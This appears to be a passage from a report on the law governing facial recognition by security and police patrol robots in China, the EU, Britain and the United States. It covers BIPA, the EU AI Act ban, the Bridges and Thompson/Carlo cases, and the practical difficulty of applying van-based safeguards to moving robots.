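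China's rules, in force since 1 June 2025, look similar to Europe's on some points. A company must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need for face recognition, assess the effects beforehand, and get separate consent where it relies on consent. If another method can achieve the same purpose, the company must not make face recognition the only way to verify identity. Face data must normally stay on the device that collected it unless the person separately agrees to its transmission. This favours storing a robot's face gallery on board rather than in the cloud.

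In public places, an organisation may install face recognition only where public security requires it, and must put up clear signs. It may not install the technology in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days. These rules apply to private robots in a shopping centre as well as to fixed cameras, but the public-security condition gives operators with official backing more freedom to use face recognition than a private landlord has.

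### The same robot in Chicago and Manchester

A hypothetical company has two warehouses, one in Chicago and one in Manchester. Each has 60 night workers and receives deliveries from 500 different lorry drivers a year. The company wants a patrol robot that recognises staff and reports everyone else. The table lists what the operator has to do before switching on facial recognition. A local lawyer would add details.

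| | Chicago | Manchester |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Decide in the contract who controls the templates | Write an assessment of the risks and of less intrusive methods, and ask staff for their views |
| Staff | Give each worker written notice and get a signed release, which can be a condition of employment | Offer an equally good alternative if relying on consent, or justify another legal ground |
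| Lorry drivers | Get a signed release before the robot scans them, or don't scan them | Find a separate legal ground for scanning them and show that it is necessary |
| Information | Publish a retention and destruction policy | Provide a privacy notice and clear signs |
| People who leave | Destroy the template when its purpose ends, and within three years at the latest | Delete the template when the site no longer needs it |
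| If the operator gets it wrong | Damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per person, and legal costs | An order to stop, compensation claims, or a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In Chicago, the law is easiest to follow for staff, because the company can include the notice and release in the paperwork for new employees and refuse to enrol anyone until they have signed. If it wants to recognise dismissed workers, it should not simply move their templates to a watch list. The release they signed was for a particular purpose and length of time, and if that purpose was opening doors, it probably doesn't cover keeping them out after they are dismissed.

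If the robot scans all 500 drivers without releases, a court could award between $500,000 and $2.5 million for one year. BIPA requires a signature, so a sign at the gate isn't enough. A form signed on a tablet at the gatehouse would meet the requirement, though it would cause a short queue. Intruders won't sign, so some legal risk remains even at a careful site. To reduce it, the robot can delete the template of anyone it doesn't recognise and send the guard only the photograph, which BIPA doesn't treat as a biometric identifier.

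The Manchester operator may not satisfy the first row of the table. If the site's records show two borrowed badges in five years, the ICO will probably ask why the company needs to scan 60 workers every night. Repeated break-ins with stolen badges would make a better case, perhaps for face matching around one high-value storeroom instead of the whole building. Deleting the drivers' templates immediately would count in the company's favour, but the company would still have processed their biometric data and would need a legal ground for doing so.

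Both warehouses can avoid most of the difficulty by having the robot match a face only to verify a badge that someone presents. If a driver has no badge, the robot calls a guard without computing a template, so it processes a stranger's face only if the stranger presents someone else's badge. The company would still need releases in Chicago and, in Manchester, to justify the check and offer an alternative.

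## The law on police use and public crowds

A company that matches faces on its own site mainly has to comply with privacy law. If the police run the robot, or a guard company runs it for them, the state must also justify scanning people it doesn't suspect of anything. The European Union bans most such scanning in real time, with a few listed exceptions. Britain relies on written police policies, which people can challenge in court, and the United States leaves it largely to cities and states.

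### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned "real-time" remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. Remote biometric identification means finding out who people are without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing them with a database. The definition covers a robot that searches a watch list, but not a door that checks an employee's face after they tap a badge.

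"Real-time" includes short delays, so the police can't avoid the ban by holding each picture for a minute. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines treat a delay as significant if the person has probably left the place before the result arrives. A place is publicly accessible if an undetermined number of people can enter, even if a company owns it and they need a ticket. Shopping centres, stadiums and stations qualify, but factories and offices that only staff and contractors enter don't.

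The police may still scan a public place in real time if this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. Searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
2. Preventing a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. Finding a suspect or convicted offender in one of 16 categories of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

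The country must also have passed a law that allows such scanning. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought. In an emergency, the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete all the data and results. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before scanning, and may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based only on a match.

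Much of what London's police do with facial recognition cameras would be illegal under these rules. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used them to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). None of the three exceptions covers routine checks on people who have already served their sentences.

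### Does the ban cover a patrol robot?

The Act's definitions cover both fixed and moving cameras. If a police robot rolls through a railway station and compares faces with a list of wanted people, the ban applies just as it would to a camera on a van.

Whether the ban applies to a guard company depends on whom it is working for. The Act counts work done "on behalf of" the police as law enforcement. One of the Commission's examples is a transport company that keeps order on trains at the request and under the supervision of the police. A guard company that loads a police list into its robot and patrols where the police tell it to would probably count as well. A shopping centre that looks for shoplifters it has banned is acting for itself, so the ban doesn't apply, but data protection law may still make the search unlawful, as it did in Mercadona's case in Spain.

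| Robot | Does the real-time ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Police robot searching a crowd for wanted people | Yes, unless an exception applies and a judge or independent authority approves |
| Guard company's robot searching a police list in a shopping centre at police request | Probably yes |
| Shopping centre's robot searching the centre's own list | No |
| Warehouse robot recognising staff on a closed site | No |
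| Police searching last week's robot video for a suspect | No, but separate rules on later searches will apply |

These answers are inferences from the definitions, and no court appears to have tested them on a robot. The hardest cases would fall between the second and third rows. For example, a shop might build its own list but send every alert to the police, who might in return suggest people to add. The more the police choose the faces or the robot's route, the harder it is to argue that the shop is acting for itself.

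The Act also forbids anyone, private or public, to build a face database with an AI system that collects pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. A site therefore can't buy a watch list made this way instead of compiling its own.

### European duties that start later

The Act classes remote biometric identification as "high-risk" even where it is legal, so the shopping centre and warehouse robots in the table would both face extra duties. A system that only verifies a claimed identity, such as one that checks the holder of a badge, is exempt.

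The supplier must manage risks, test accuracy, document the system and have it assessed before selling it. The software must log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which pictures led to a match and who checked the result. The site's operator must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell employees before using it at work.

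The most awkward requirement for a night patrol may be that two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A site with one guard on duty would need a second person in a remote control room. The law can exempt the police from this rule where it would be disproportionate, so a private guard may have to meet a stricter standard than a police officer.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The delay doesn't affect the ban on real-time police use.

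### Why South Wales Police lost

Britain is outside the EU and has no statute on facial recognition. Its police rely on their common law duty to prevent and detect crime, which lets them take and use photographs. They need a specific statutory power to take fingerprints or DNA because an officer has to touch the person or take a sample. The courts have decided that police don't need such a power for live facial recognition because it isn't physically intrusive.

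Ed Bridges brought the first major legal challenge to police use of facial recognition. South Wales Police had probably scanned him twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

Both courts accepted that scanning a face interferes with the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, even if the software deletes the data almost at once. The state may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", which requires published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The Court of Appeal found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to list and where to put the cameras. One category of the list covered anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence.

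The force also lost on two other points. It had wrongly assumed that the rules were clear enough, which made its data protection assessment inadequate. The force had also never done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the supplier had kept the training data secret. A force that leases a robot can't meet its duty to check for bias by relying on the manufacturer's assurances.

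But Bridges did not win on every point. The Court of Appeal thought the effect on him personally was small and proportionate to the benefits. It also didn't require the police to reasonably suspect that a wanted person was nearby, or to limit their lists to serious criminals. South Wales Police could therefore resume using the cameras once they had written better rules.

### Thompson and Carlo

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged London's rules in the High Court in May 2024. Police had stopped Thompson after a false match with his brother, and Carlo is the director of Big Brother Watch. Within weeks, the Metropolitan Police asked to pause the case while they reviewed their policy, accepting that some of it could seem more permissive than they intended. The police published a new policy that September and later paid Thompson a settlement.

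The new policy no longer lets officers list people merely because they are victims, associates of someone else on the list or "at risk of harm", according to Big Brother Watch. Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy too, but two judges dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy still left officers too much choice about where to use live facial recognition and whom to look for, so that the force could in practice pick almost any busy part of London. They accepted that the police have the power to use the technology, and they didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate.

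Holgate and Farbey replied that a power isn't unlawful for its breadth alone. The test is whether its scope depends "on the will of those who apply it" rather than on rules. They contrasted two earlier cases about stop and search. British terrorism law had let officers search people on a hunch, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in 2010. A power to search for knives was upheld in 2015 because it required a reasonable belief in the need for it, a defined area, a time limit and written records.

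According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the London policy lets police use the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, or where specific intelligence suggests that a listed person will be present. The argument in court was about crime hotspots.

According to Page, writing on the legal blog Inforrm, the police find these hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon becomes a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top 25% for its Command Unit, one of the force's large districts. The policy also limits the watch list at hotspots to five categories of people, defined by types of offence or court orders.

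On crime data alone, about a quarter of the hexagons would qualify, and even the quietest district would have some because the cut-off is relative. Big Brother Watch says its expert evidence showed that the policy allows cameras across the "vast majority" of London. The judges refused to admit that evidence, reasoning that the policy's reach didn't determine whether it was lawful, so they did not decide whether the estimate was right.

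Thompson and Carlo also objected that the police can use "operational experience" as well as crime data to choose hotspots. The judges read this as the force's collective knowledge, applied under senior officers' supervision, and called it "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch. They added that the number of passers-by isn't a criterion for choosing a hotspot, and that many busy places don't qualify.

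The judgment therefore settles only that London's policy is clear enough. The judges didn't decide whether scanning millions of people is necessary or proportionate. They heard no separate claim under the equality duty, a ground on which South Wales Police had lost. They accepted that the force may have used the same watch list at two different places, but the case didn't cover whether officers followed the policy. They also refused to speculate about permanent cameras or links with CCTV networks. By the same reasoning, the ruling doesn't settle whether the policy would be adequate for a police robot.

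On the day of the judgment, Carlo said both claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*, and Big Brother Watch began raising money. There seems to have been no public announcement since then that the Court of Appeal will hear the case.

### What the British government has decided

The government closed its consultation on new rules on 12 February 2026 and responded on 4 November. It plans a statute to govern how the police and other public bodies use facial recognition. A new watchdog would monitor compliance and could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, sex and race.

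The statute would also require the police to base each use on intelligence, so that they scan only where they believe wanted people "could be present". Bridges asked for a similar requirement, but the courts thought it unnecessary. Its effect would depend on the final wording. In a city of nine million, a wanted person could be present on nearly any busy street, so that wording would rule out very few places. The test would be much stricter if the police had to believe that wanted people "are likely to be" present.

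Page wanted the same limits for private operators as for the police. The government instead promises a separate legal code for businesses that use facial recognition against crime, so a shopping centre's robot may come under different rules from the police. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises measures to keep the two approaches consistent.

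Much of the plan is still vague. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the direction but asks how anyone will measure necessity, who will enforce the private code and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He expects facial recognition to spread to body-worn cameras and drones, and wants Parliament to be able to add technologies to the framework later. The details should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced when Webster commented on 17 November.

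### Police, regulator and campaigners

The best argument for police use of the cameras is that looking for wanted people in public is already officers' job, and the cameras help them do it better. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes Mark Rowley, who heads the Metropolitan Police, arguing that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology". The force can also point out that an officer decides what to do after each alert, and that its policy has survived a court challenge.

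The fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in six months. The Home Office also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. These falls are weaker evidence than the arrests because the announcement does not compare the area with similar ones that had no cameras. The police nevertheless planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

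The data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a position between the police and their critics. It holds that existing law already covers facial recognition, because data protection law requires the police to show that processing biometric data is strictly necessary and to assess the risks first. But the Information Commissioner also called for a binding code of practice as early as 2019 and intervened in the Bridges case. Relying on existing law lets the regulator examine a particular robot on a particular route without waiting for Parliament. However, "strictly necessary" is open to interpretation, and forces may interpret it differently until somebody challenges them.

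Big Brother Watch wants the police to halt new deployments until Parliament has passed a law. Its strongest argument is that people in Britain can generally walk down a street without telling the police who they are, and a face scan takes away that choice even when the police don't suspect them of anything. The organisation would accept the technology only in the most serious cases.

It is particularly worried about cameras that can be brought to a person. In November 2026, London's police began a trial in which 100 officers can scan people's faces with a handheld device. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that in South Wales, Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of such scans but only 7% of the population. Where officers patrol could explain part of that gap, but a handheld device also lets an officer choose whom to scan, which a camera on a van doesn't. A remote operator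 who steers a robot towards people would also be able to choose.

In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the human rights organisation Liberty asks Britain to borrow from the EU by listing permitted purposes and requiring approval from someone independent of the police. Ministers announced a major expansion in January 2026 while the consultation was still open, which Liberty said undermined the consultation.

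The main disagreement is over who should approve a deployment before it starts. In London, senior police officers authorise their own force's deployments, and the proposed watchdog appears mainly designed to supervise forces and act when they break the rules. Liberty wants someone outside the police to give approval first, as under the European ban. That would slow the police down, which could matter if an attacker is on the way to a stadium, though the EU's 24-hour emergency rule deals with much of this problem. There is little reason why a robot's planned patrol couldn't be approved in advance.

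### American limits

The United States has no federal statute that generally limits police use of facial recognition. In 2019, San Francisco became the first city to ban its own agencies from using it, and other cities, including Boston and Minneapolis, followed. Some states have chosen narrower limits. Washington and Colorado generally require a warrant or an emergency for real-time identification or continuing surveillance. Maine bans most government use but lets police request searches in serious cases. Virginia lets police search for suspects but not track an identified person's movements in public in real time.

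Whether a law applies can depend on how the camera is carried. From 2020 until the end of 2022, California banned facial recognition on cameras that police officers wore or carried. Huntington Park leased its K5 during that period, but the ban wouldn't have stopped the police from matching faces with it, because the robot moves on its own wheels.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable government searches. The Supreme Court has not decided whether comparing a passer-by's face with a watch list is a search. In 1973 it remarked that nobody can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world", which suggests that a single scan in a public place is not a search.

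Courts treat long-term tracking differently from brief observation. In 2018 the US Supreme Court decided that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. It said it was not questioning the use of ordinary security cameras. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aeroplanes that recorded movements across the city. Both cases concerned other technologies, but they suggest a robot that checks each face and then deletes it would probably be easier to defend in court than a fleet that stores every match and can reconstruct where a person has been for a month.

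The Fourth Amendment binds private companies only when they act for the government, and many privacy laws don't apply to the government. This can leave a gap in protection when a government leases a robot from a private company. For example, a guard company that patrols an Illinois bus station for the city could use the contractor exemption in the state's biometric privacy act. If the city has no facial recognition rules of its own, passengers may have only the Constitution's uncertain protection.

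Limits on police use can also leave a gap when a private operator runs the cameras and the police only receive the results. New Orleans had restricted police use of facial recognition to searches for particular suspects in serious cases. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private non-profit, Project NOLA, had been matching faces live on more than 200 cameras and sending alerts to officers' phones. The police chief had paused the alerts the month before. A robot company could supply alerts in the same way.

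Lawmakers can close this gap by regulating the information as well as the equipment. San Francisco's ban covers facial recognition results that city agencies get from someone else's system, with some exceptions. A city that leases a robot can put the same rule in the contract and specify who may search the video afterwards. New York's police promised not to match faces with their subway K5, but they made that decision themselves and could have changed it.

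### Rules written for a van

Safeguards for live facial recognition are mostly designed for deployments in which the police park a van, put up signs, scan for a few hours and leave. No court or regulator cited here has worked out how to apply them to a patrol robot, so the comparison below is this report's own analysis.

The hardest requirement for a patrolling robot to meet is staying in a fixed place. London's officers have to justify a small area, and the position of the van keeps the scan within it. An SMP robot that patrols at 4 to 6 km/h could travel 20 to 30 km in five hours and leave the approved area many times. It might also pass a clinic, a school or a mosque, where people have more reason to expect privacy. Software can switch off matching when the robot crosses a boundary, but satellite positioning is often wrong by several metres between tall buildings, so the boundary needs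 a margin. The zoom camera can also film people on the other side of the boundary while the robot is still inside it.

Warning people before they are scanned is also difficult. A sign on a van's route can warn people early enough to take another street, but a sign on a robot arrives with the camera. Suppose people can read the sign from 10 m, and the robot's zoom camera can recognise a face at the 50 m that SMP claims. If the robot and a pedestrian approach each other at 1.4 m/s each, the robot could scan the pedestrian 14 seconds before they can read the sign. If the camera worked only at 2 m, the pedestrian would have about three seconds to read the sign and turn away, and they may still meet the robot again around the corner.

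Limiting face matching to a set time is easier to program than limiting it to a set place, but it protects people less. If the police announce that a van will be outside a station from two until six, people can avoid it. A robot could also match faces only between two and six, but unless its route was published, nobody would know which streets to avoid. Publishing the route would also help wanted people avoid the robot, but the police already accept that drawback when they announce where a van will be.

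The authorising officer would also find a robot patrol hard to assess. London's policy requires an assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate, including its effect on protests. If a demonstration starts near a van, the officers can see it and switch off the cameras. A robot on a long route may roll into a demonstration that nobody considered when approving the patrol, and a remote operator would have to notice in time to switch off its cameras. If the robot patrols every day, somebody also has to renew the watch list and the reasons for it every day, or the approval becomes a formality.

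The police could avoid most of these problems by using the robot like a van. It would drive to an approved spot with matching switched off, stop beside signs that staff had put up earlier, and start scanning only when an officer was there. It would lose much of the advantage of being able to move, but it would take sharper pictures.

Closed sites are more promising than open streets, which have no gate where people can be told about the scanning. A stadium can put signs at every gate, limit face matching to the hours of the game and keep the robot inside the fence. Visitors would know before they entered that a robot might scan them anywhere inside, though a supporter with a ticket has little real choice.

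In one respect, a robot could be easier to supervise than an officer with a handheld device, because it can record its position, direction and software state every second. An inspector could use that log to check whether the robot had matched faces outside the approved area. The police would have to write into the contract that the inspector can access the log without asking the company that leases out the robot.
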